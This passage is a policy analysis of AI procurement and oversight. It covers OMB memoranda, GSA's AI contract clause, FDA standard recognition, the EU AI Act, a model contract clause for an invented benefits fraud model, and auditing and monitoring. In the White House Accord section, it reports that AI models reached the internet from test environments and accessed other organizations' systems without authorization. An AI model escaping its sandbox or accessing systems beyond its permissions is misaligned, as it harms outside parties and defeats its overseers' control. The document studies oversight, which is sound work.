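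The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the Third Circuit misapplied the Supreme Court's recent *Warhol* decision, which it says requires courts to examine a copier's purpose precisely rather than accept a lofty description of it. The financial objection seems stronger to an official who relies on these standards, because ASTM may write fewer of them if free copies take away much of its income. The court acknowledged that risk but lacked the evidence to assess it.

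The UpCodes ruling is preliminary. The court decided only that UpCodes was likely to win, and evidence about ASTM's sales could still change the result. Neither appeals court held that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, and neither ordered a publisher to provide free copies. An agency that wants everyone to be able to read its rule should negotiate free access to the standard with the publisher before proposing the rule, or write the main requirements in its own words.

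### Recognition by FDA

The Food and Drug Administration can accept a standard without making it mandatory. Section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 1997, lets FDA recognize all or part of a standard for medical devices. A manufacturer can then meet a matching requirement in FDA's review by submitting a declaration that its device conforms to the standard. For example, FDA recognizes IEC 62304, which covers how developers should build and maintain medical device software.

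The manufacturer can use another method if it shows that the device meets the legal requirement. FDA can ask for the data behind a declaration and reject the declaration if the data don't support it. Submitting a false declaration is illegal.

FDA can recognize a new edition of a standard by publishing a notice and updating its public database, and it often accepts the old edition during a transition period. It can also exclude clauses it disagrees with. The 2016 Cures Act lets anyone ask FDA to recognize a standard, and FDA must answer within 60 days with its reasons. This process suits fast-moving technology much better than incorporation by reference.

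Recognition works partly because FDA already has the power to keep a device off the market and staff who can evaluate the evidence. The hypothetical benefits agency has no such review process. It could still borrow the idea by keeping a list of standards it accepts as evidence for particular contract terms and revising the list each year. A vendor that conformed to a listed standard would have less to prove, but only on the subject that standard covers.

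### What OMB requires in AI contracts

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to contracts awarded under solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts since then. OMB has added to the memorandum but not replaced it. The memorandum excludes national security systems, intelligence agencies and common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. The fraud model is a specialized product, so the memorandum would cover it.

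OMB defines explainability in a footnote as an agency's "ability to provide evidence or reasons for system output". The definition doesn't specify who needs the reasons or whether they have to be true. OMB only encourages agencies to prioritize documentation that helps with explainability, "where appropriate".

The terms on testing are much stronger. Contracts must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system's performance, for instance every quarter. When an agency conducts an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble the data in real use, and the vendor should not be able to see it. The vendor must provide the access and time the agency needs. If the vendor does the testing, the agency must supervise closely and require results detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce, if practicable. A contract cannot stop the agency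 from sharing the vendor's test methods and results internally.

Agencies have more discretion over what happens after a poor result. OMB encourages them to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and that the vendor restore the previous version if the new one fails. Agencies should also consider requiring notice of new features. The invented agency needs to make all three mandatory, because an update could invalidate months of test results.

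For high-impact uses, the contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21. But a footnote in M-25-22 describes high-impact AI as serving as "the primary basis" for a decision, while the definition it cites has "a principal basis". An agency that copied the footnote into a contract could exempt systems that M-25-21 covers. Citing the definition in M-25-21 directly would avoid this. An agency that wants the vendor to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework must also write that into the contract. The law firm Wiley points out in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025) that M-25-21 doesn't refer to the framework.

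In December 2025, OMB added rules for buying large language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out the president's order that such models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request at least four things from vendors:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often summarizes the training, known risks and test scores
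- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

If its planned use justifies it, an agency can ask for more information, including system prompts, content filters, the results and methods of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made. It can also ask about features that make a model cite its sources. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

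Most of this documentation describes the model in general, so a vendor could supply all of it without explaining why the model flagged one claim. Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to change those contracts only "to the extent practicable", and before exercising an option to extend them. The criticism of self-evaluation is fair for M-26-04 on its own, but agencies can and should combine the vendor's documents with the independent testing in M-25-22.

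M-26-04 would not automatically cover the hypothetical fraud model, because that model scores structured data and isn't a language model. It would apply if the agency bought a language model to extract facts from claim files. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it, but its expiry doesn't remove terms already in a contract. It was still influencing purchases in October 2026, when the Pentagon issued procurement guidance on the same two principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

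OMB also advises agencies to identify these requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which supports termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label may help the government under the False Claims Act, which penalizes contractors that knowingly make materially false claims for payment, but it isn't conclusive. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment doesn't automatically make it material. An agency that kept paying while it knew the letters were false would weaken its own case.

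### GSA's 2026 contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, spent much of 2026 writing a standard AI clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for any AI capabilities and would have covered the fraud model. After substantial objections from industry, GSA narrowed the clause to large language models in its June draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that this draft also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause.

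GSA released the final text in late September as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its acquisition regulation before completing a formal rulemaking. The clause, 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause will remain policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation. It took effect about seven months after the first public draft, faster than most regulations, but GSA could rescind it just as quickly.

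Under the clause, the government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and can suspend the model at any time. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model respond accurately and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. If the government terminates for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including the online terms a user accepts by clicking. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours.

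The contractor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. That could be too slow if the hypothetical agency used a language model to choose which claims to investigate. The agency handles 200,000 legitimate claims a year, or about 3,850 a week. If an update raised the share it wrongly flagged from 1% to 3%, the model would send about 77 more honest claimants to investigators in that week.

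The clause applies where a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, so it would not cover the fraud model itself. GSA designed the clause mainly to protect government data, and it doesn't require reasons for individual decisions.

### The European presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act gives technical standards a larger role. The Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, records, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. A European standards body writes each harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, and the presumption begins once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

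Companies can comply without using harmonised standards, but they then have to show how their systems meet the law's general wording. This resembles FDA recognition, except that the presumption of conformity applies across many industries. By contrast, a US regulation that incorporates a standard can make the standard itself compulsory.

Being a European standard isn't enough to create the presumption. Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but its standards committee has been writing a separate quality management standard for the Act, because 42001 focuses on the organization's own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. An American vendor's 42001 certificate therefore doesn't show that its product meets the Act.

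The Commission asked in 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Without the standards, companies would have had to decide for themselves what terms such as "appropriate" accuracy meant, then perhaps redo the work when the standards arrived. In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates on which the duties would start even if these were still late.

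The amendment that followed, known as the Digital Omnibus, set fixed dates instead. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

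Late standards were the main reason for the delay, but it was avoidable. The duties were already law, and Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. The delay gave companies time to avoid duplicate work, but people affected by the systems have to wait at least 16 months longer for the protections. A US agency can avoid this problem by setting a fixed start date and its own test for the requirement, then accepting compliance with a standard as evidence once a good one exists.

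The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, which US procurement policy does not. Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the organization that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to what the fraud model's claimants need, but the word "meaningful" again leaves open how to test whether the reasons are true.

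In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024), the EU's highest court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them justified disclosure. The ruling required the Commission to grant access to the standards in the case, whereas the American courts only protected people who had posted copies themselves.

### A model clause for the invented fraud model

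The following clause is an invented example that an agency's lawyers and contracting staff would need to adapt. Attachment A would contain the test procedures and the score at which a claim goes to an investigator.

1. Scope. This clause covers the claim-scoring model, every later version of it, and the software that selects reasons for letters to claimants.
2. Explanation. For each claim the model flags, the Contractor shall identify the facts that raised the score most, up to four, and the record each fact came from. At least 462 of 500 randomly chosen letters shall pass the accuracy test in Attachment A.
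3. Evidence. Each version shall wrongly flag no more than 17 of 2,550 legitimate claims, which the Agency shall draw at random and keep from the Contractor. The same 1% limit applies to people who recently fled a flood or a violent home, using the separate sample in Attachment A. Results apply only to the tested version and expire after 12 months.
4. Standard. The Contractor shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for this product and shall not exclude control A.6.2.4. A later edition applies only if both parties agree in writing. Conformity does not replace items 2 and 3.
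5. Access. The Contractor shall let the Agency and its auditor run the model on real and altered claims, and shall provide version and test records within 10 working days of a request. The Contractor shall give 30 days' notice of any change and shall not use a new version on live claims until the Agency accepts its test results.
6. Remedy. If a version fails item 2 or 3, the Agency may suspend it at once. The Contractor shall restore the last version that passed within two working days and correct the failure within 30 days, both at its own expense. If it does not, the Agency may terminate the contract for default. Items 2, 3 and 5 are material to payment.

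The numbers come from the agency's earlier decisions. The agency wants at least 90% of letters to give the true main reasons. If exactly 90% did, a sample of 500 would contain 462 or more accurate letters only about 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the real share is above 90%. The limit of 17 wrong flags in 2,550 claims comes from the agency's test plan.

The threshold has to be in the attachment because the rate of wrong flags depends on it. If the agency could lower the threshold after signing, the vendor would fairly object that the agency had caused the extra flags.

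The clause names control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, because the vendor could otherwise justify leaving it out. The clause also requires access to altered claims because the accuracy test for the letters depends on them.

A vendor may object that the remedies are harsh and raise its price to cover them. The remedies do impose a cost, especially on a small company, and the agency could reduce it by paying for the investigators who establish which test claims are legitimate. The agency shouldn't give up the right to suspend a failing version, because the model would keep referring honest people to investigators while the two sides negotiated. The agency also needs a plan for working without the model, since a vendor whose first version fails has no earlier version to restore.

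The clause covers only what the vendor can control. If investigators ignore accurate explanations, or the agency takes six weeks to clear an honest claimant, the agency has to fix that itself. The clause also gives the claimant no right to sue the vendor, which is why her right to be given reasons belongs in the regulation.

### Too vague and too precise

Suppose the agency had written only "the model must be explainable". The vendor could deliver a chart of which inputs matter most across all claims, and point out that OMB's own definition requires only "evidence or reasons for system output". The agency could reply that it wanted reasons for each claimant, but it hadn't asked for them. Courts often interpret a hidden ambiguity in a government contract against the government, because the government drafted the contract, so the agency might have to pay extra for those explanations.

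Adding "to claimants" would rule out the chart but not a letter that gives false reasons. "Accurately explainable to claimants" would be better still, but the parties would have no agreed way to settle a dispute. The vendor's expert could produce a list using SHAP, the agency's expert could produce a different one using LIME, and each expert could defend their own list.

A clause can also be too precise. The agency might require the vendor to "calculate SHAP values against the average claim from 2026 and list the four largest". Compliance would be easy to check when the parties signed. But if the agency later replaced the model with a readable one-page scorecard, the vendor would still have to calculate SHAP values. The letter would list four facts even if only one had mattered to the claim. And if researchers found a better method, the vendor could keep sending worse reasons and still comply.

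Circular A-119 asks agencies to consider how far a standard sets performance criteria instead of design criteria, and OMB encourages performance-based contracts for AI. The model clause follows this approach by specifying how many letters must be right and leaving the explanation method to the vendor. But the accuracy test in Attachment A is also a method, and it will become outdated too. For instance, a better test might be developed for factors that matter only in combination.

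The agency should therefore schedule a yearly review of the attachment, just before it decides whether to extend the contract. Contracts for commercial products generally change only by written agreement, so the vendor could refuse a stricter test in the middle of the term. The agency will have more bargaining power when the vendor is waiting for an extension.

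## Checking compliance before and after deployment

The model clause lets the hypothetical benefits agency test its vendor's fraud model and suspend a version that fails. Someone still has to run the tests, question the results and notice if the agency stops following its own rules. That person could work for the agency, a private auditor or another part of government.

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness | Power over the invented model |
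|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer inside the agency | Can see the claim files and talk to investigators at any time | May answer to people who want the model launched | Can object, but can delay the launch only if the agency allows it |
| Private auditor | Works outside the chain of command and may have seen many similar systems | The client pays and often sets the scope | Whatever the contract provides |
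| Government body outside the program, such as an inspector general | Doesn't need the vendor's business and can often demand records | Has few staff and usually arrives after launch | Can investigate and publish, but normally can't switch the model off |

### OMB's seven minimum practices

All of these checkers would start with M-25-21, in which OMB requires seven practices for high-impact AI.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What a checker of the invented model could ask for |
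|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks | Results for the 2,550 legitimate claims, and the plan for flood victims |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data, effects on rights, costs and independent review, with the signature of whoever accepts the risk | An assessment of the version now in use |
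| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its use | Monthly counts of honest people flagged |
| Training | Train and assess the people who act on the output | Investigators' results on files with planted errors |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe "when practicable" | The name of the person who can stop the model, and the date of the last drill |
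| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | How long appeals take and how many succeed |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they report | Changes the agency made after complaints |

These practices require agencies to carry out certain activities but don't set the results they must achieve. The agency could find that its model flags 10% of honest claimants, record that, have an official sign the assessment and still satisfy the first two rows. OMB also tells agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but lets them decide what level is appropriate. So a checker can hold the agency to the 1% limit on wrong flags only because the agency adopted that limit.

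### Independent review inside the agency

Someone in the agency who was not involved in developing the system must review the impact assessment for concerns and gaps. The official who accepts the risk must receive any comments before signing. The official can sign despite the reviewer's objections, and OMB doesn't require a response to them.

OMB wants agencies to let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risk, and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the AI's results. For the invented model, that could be the head of the fraud unit. She would understand the system well, but her superiors may judge her by how much fraud she catches rather than how long honest people wait for their money. The reviewer could also come from her unit, since OMB rules out only people who helped develop the model.

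Bank regulators have asked for more than this. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered the models banks use for tasks such as setting loan terms and estimating losses, including models they buy. The guidance called for "effective challenge", or criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on three conditions:

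- Incentives: the critics are separate enough from the model's developers, and their pay and workplace culture reward them for finding problems.
- Competence: they know enough about the model and its use to criticize it.
- Influence: they have the authority and the backing of senior managers to make others act on their criticism.

SR 11-7 also called for reviewers to have some independence from a model's users as well as its developers. Validation, the formal check of a model, had three parts. For the fraud model, reviewers would first ask whether the design makes sense, for instance why filing at night should be a sign of fraud. They would then monitor whether the model still works as intended when its data or surroundings change. Finally, they would compare its scores with what investigators found.

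The regulators' approach has changed since 2011. In October 2025, for example, the OCC clarified that community banks don't have to validate their models every year. An official should therefore borrow the three conditions without citing the 2011 letter as current guidance.

Influence is probably the condition agencies are most likely to neglect. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before one of its models was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the report is right, some staff saw a problem but couldn't get it fixed.

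The hypothetical agency could pair a reviewer from its appeals office with a statistician and have both report to the chief AI officer. It could also let them delay a launch until the official has answered each objection in writing. This would slow some good projects, and a small agency may not have a statistician to spare. But the delay and staff time are modest for a system that scores more than 200,000 claims a year.

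### Private auditors and accreditation

Standards bodies use the term "conformity assessment" for testing, inspection, audits and certification that show whether something meets a standard. Accreditation gives customers a reason to trust a private firm that does this work, because a separate body examines the firm and formally recognizes it as competent and impartial.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 for firms that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers, by adding requirements specific to AI, including requirements for auditors' competence and the length of audits. Under the general standard, a firm can't certify a management system that it helped design. Certificates normally last three years, and the certifier checks the system at least once a year in between.

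Suppose the fraud model's vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited firm. The agency has good reason to believe that competent outsiders examined how the vendor manages AI, but the certificate doesn't cover the 1% limit on wrong flags. To check whether the model meets that limit, the agency should commission a separate test from people who can sample claims and analyze the results. A firm's accreditation to certify management systems doesn't show that it has those skills.

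An accredited auditor may still go easy on the vendor or agency that pays it, in the hope of being hired again. One solution is for the agency's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct independently of the agency's managers, to choose the auditor and receive the report first.

### Regulators and government testers

Government bodies differ mainly in whether they can stop a system. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medical device off the market, and bank examiners can order a bank to correct unsafe practices. NIST's center for frontier models has neither power. It leads evaluations of early model versions under voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

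The agency does not need outside approval to launch the hypothetical fraud model. OMB can request records of the minimum practices and hold periodic accountability reviews, and the inspector general and the Government Accountability Office can audit the agency. These checks give the agency a reason to keep honest records, but they may come long after the model has first caused a claimant to miss a rent payment.

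### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Some accounts call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House commitments. The two-page document has four main commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

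1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
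4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The wording on unintended access followed several incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

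The Accord itself had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines given in a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
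| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance |

The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but their minimum standards aren't due until a month later, so some auditors may start work before they have standards to check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the last commitment is only to "aim" to hold a meeting.

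The Accord and the December commitments leave four matters open that would determine how much an audit is worth:

- Scope: a company could ask its auditor to examine only released models, although some of the reported incidents happened during testing.
- Criteria: the companies write their own internal standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows a weak one.
- Qualifications: a company could hire an accounting firm that has never tested a frontier model, or a testing group that has never audited a company's controls.
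- Publication: the auditor reports to a board committee, and the company doesn't have to publish the findings.

### The auditors' objections

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, independent review of assessors' work, and disclosure of conflicts of interest, such as a firm evaluating safety controls it helped design. She also wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings.

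Another auditor makes a similar appeal in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary tagged with the name of the audit firm A-LIGN. The auditor argues that a credible market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both firms could gain from such rules. Accreditation requirements would bring work to firms that are already accredited and could exclude small research groups that are better at testing models. But the argument about undercutting is sound, because a company that can choose any auditor has a reason to choose a cheap and friendly one. Congress dealt with a similar problem in financial auditing in 2002, after the Enron scandal, by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and barring those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The Accord has no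 equivalent to the board or the consulting restriction.

Rules for AI auditors should probably cover independence and disclosure first, since these don't depend on settled science. Qualifications are harder to regulate. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other group lacks, so requiring a mixed team would be better than requiring a single license. She also points to a new service that combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

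### The case for voluntary terms

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to Duball, he argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into" them, and that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the commitments as a start. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

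The best argument for this approach is speed. Congress has not agreed on a law, but the six companies accepted dates within about ten weeks of signing. A voluntary audit could also show what is practical before anyone writes a binding rule. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions open.

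The argument from complexity is weaker. If outsiders can't understand these models, the external auditors in the third commitment can't do much, and if outsiders can understand them, complexity is no reason to make the audits voluntary. Law enforcement also acts mainly after someone has caused harm. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the risks.

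Microsoft, which is not among the six signatories, wants the government to do more of the checking. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes combining companies' own evaluations with evaluations by qualified third parties and government testing, which would be mandatory before release for the most advanced models. Companies would no longer choose their examiner where the risks are greatest, but the government would need more staff and a more stable testing center than it has now.

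The Commerce Department's NTIA had proposed a broader system in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024. The report treated audits as one part of a chain in which developers disclose information, independent evaluators check it, and regulators, courts or customers impose consequences. NTIA recommended that agencies help write guidelines for auditors and require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI where needed. It also proposed national registries of high-risk uses and of audits, and a database of incidents.

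The Accord includes independent evaluation but not public disclosure beforehand or consequences afterward. However, NTIA's report was only advice, while the Accord has at least produced commitments from named companies. An official who wants more can require the missing parts in a contract, for example by having a vendor hand over its full audit report, including findings the vendor disputes.

### Monitoring after launch

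A signed approval describes the system as it was when the approval was signed. OMB requires monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or its use. For the hypothetical fraud model, some of this monitoring takes less work than testing before launch, because investigators already examine every flagged claim, and each honest claimant they clear counts as a wrong flag.

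With 200,000 legitimate claims a year, the 1% limit allows about 167 wrong flags in an average month. A model exactly at the limit would exceed 192 by chance in fewer than 3% of months. The agency could therefore start an inquiry whenever the count exceeds 192.

That alarm could miss a serious problem among people who recently fled a flood or a violent home. They file about 333 legitimate claims a month, so the limit allows only three or four wrong flags. The agency could set a separate alarm for this group at eight wrong flags a month. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of these claims would set it off in about 2% of months, while one that wrongly flagged 3% would set it off in about 78%. This works only for people the agency can identify as members of the group.

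These counts miss two kinds of error. If investigators wrongly deny an honest claim, the agency will record the flag as correct. And since nobody investigates claims the model passes, missed fraud won't appear in the counts. The agency can find both kinds of error by giving a random sample of claims from each group to a second investigator who doesn't see the score.

### Fail-safes and shutdown

Monthly counts are too slow to catch a sudden failure. Suppose the agency's link to the state employer register breaks one night, and the model treats every employer as missing. If the model normally flags about 200 claims a week, the agency could program it to stop at 300, keep paying everyone and alert a named person, even if no one yet understands what went wrong.

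OMB requires an appropriate fail-safe only when it is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. Under the second condition, an agency that has never had a fail-safe could cite that as a reason not to add one. A contract or internal policy can omit this condition.

The rule on shutdown is firmer. If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue" the AI. For the fraud model, "safely" should mean that payments continue and investigators have another way to choose cases, such as tips and a random sample. An agency that can't work without the model will be tempted to find the model compliant.

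The agency also decides for itself whether it has complied, and claimants can't sue to enforce the rule. The inspector general could report a violation, and OMB could press the agency to act. The shutdown rule therefore depends on the agency's willingness to report its own failures, which is another reason to give the internal reviewer real authority.

### Waivers

An agency can keep using AI without following a minimum practice if its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Unlike a determination that a use isn't high-impact, a waiver is for a use that the rules cover, and it excuses the agency from one or more of them. The officer must assess the risks of the specific system and conclude in writing that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

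OMB attaches several conditions:

- The officer can't delegate the decision and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid.
- The agency must track waivers centrally and reassess them when conditions change significantly.
- The agency must report the scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver.
- The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and government-wide policy allow, or state that it has none.

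Suppose a hurricane brings the hypothetical agency 50,000 extra claims, and the agency wants to launch a faster version of the fraud model without the usual test. The officer might reasonably find that the test would delay critical work. But most of the new claims come from the people an earlier version wrongly flagged most often, so waiving the test could increase the risk it was meant to measure. The officer could limit the waiver to 60 days and require the agency to keep paying flagged claimants.

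The duty to publish waivers is easier to check than most of the other duties because an outsider can look for the summary without access to the model or its data. If an agency has published neither a summary nor a statement that it has no waivers, it has probably missed a requirement, unless another law or policy prevents publication.

### Appeals as evidence

Human review and appeals mainly correct individual decisions, but they can also reveal faults in the model. If one county accounts for 5% of claims but 30% of successful appeals, the agency should examine how the model handles claims from that county. Someone has to record the reasons for each reversal in a form engineers can search.

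A low number of appeals would not show that the model is accurate, because people may not know that the agency used a model, or may give up because they can't miss work for a hearing. OMB asks agencies to avoid placing unnecessary burdens on people who seek a remedy. The hypothetical agency could go further. If one appeal shows that the model misread a flood-zone address, the agency could find and correct other cases flagged for the same reason without waiting for those people to appeal.

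### Approving updates in advance

A model has to be checked again when it changes, but a full review of every small update would discourage useful repairs. For medical devices, the FDA can reduce this problem through predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make changes the agency has reviewed in advance without a new submission for each one. Congress authorized the plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on using them for AI-enabled software two years later.

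A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The guidance recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining software that reads X-rays on images from newer machines.
2. A protocol for making each change, including the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

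If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the manufacturer can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

The invented agency could adopt a similar plan for retraining the fraud model on recent claims. The official would approve the method in advance, and a new version that passed every test could replace the old one without a new impact assessment. New inputs, a lower threshold or a new use for the scores would fall outside the plan. OMB already requires the impact assessment to include a schedule for reassessment and requirements for retesting after significant modifications, which it defines as changes that make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading.

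However, frequent updates weaken the tests. A model with a true wrong-flag rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the agency's test. If the vendor submitted 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). With four versions, it would be about 19%. Each test also requires 2,550 fresh legitimate claims, so monthly updates would use more than 30,000 a year, and investigators would have to check them all. Quarterly updates, with an exception for urgent repairs, would be cheaper and safer.

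### How agencies have complied

OMB's 2024 memorandum gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to apply its minimum practices or stop using the AI, unless they obtained a waiver or an extension of up to a year. Agencies received 206 extensions. If each extension covered one of the 227 uses that agencies had flagged in that month's inventory, about nine in ten of those uses were not fully compliant by the deadline. Some may still have had safeguards, because an extension could cover a single missing practice.

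OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-21 before the longest extensions ran out. The new memorandum gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document the new practices. It allows waivers but has no general provision for extensions, so after that date an agency with a non-compliant use has to fix it, obtain a waiver or discontinue it.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards. Because the figure comes from the 2025 inventory, it can't show whether agencies met the April 2026 deadline. It also measures missing information rather than missing safeguards. A blank entry for appeals might mean that claimants can't appeal, or that the program has an established appeals process and an employee skipped the question. A completed entry can mislead too, since "impact assessment: yes" could refer to a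 careful study or to a brief document that nobody read.

OMB requires agencies to document the practices as well as carry them out, so an agency without those records has been out of compliance since April 2026, even if its safeguards work. A blank in the inventory doesn't prove that the records are missing, but it prevents the public from finding out whether they exist.

An inspector general could distinguish poor reporting from missing checks with fairly little effort by choosing 50 high-impact uses at random and requesting the test results, signed assessment and last three months of monitoring data for each. If nearly all the agencies produced them within a week, the 85% figure would mostly reflect poor reporting. If many had to create the documents after the request, those agencies would have been running high-impact AI without the required checks. The 2026 inventories should give the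 first government-wide picture since the deadline, but confirming that the safeguards are in place will require examining the underlying records.
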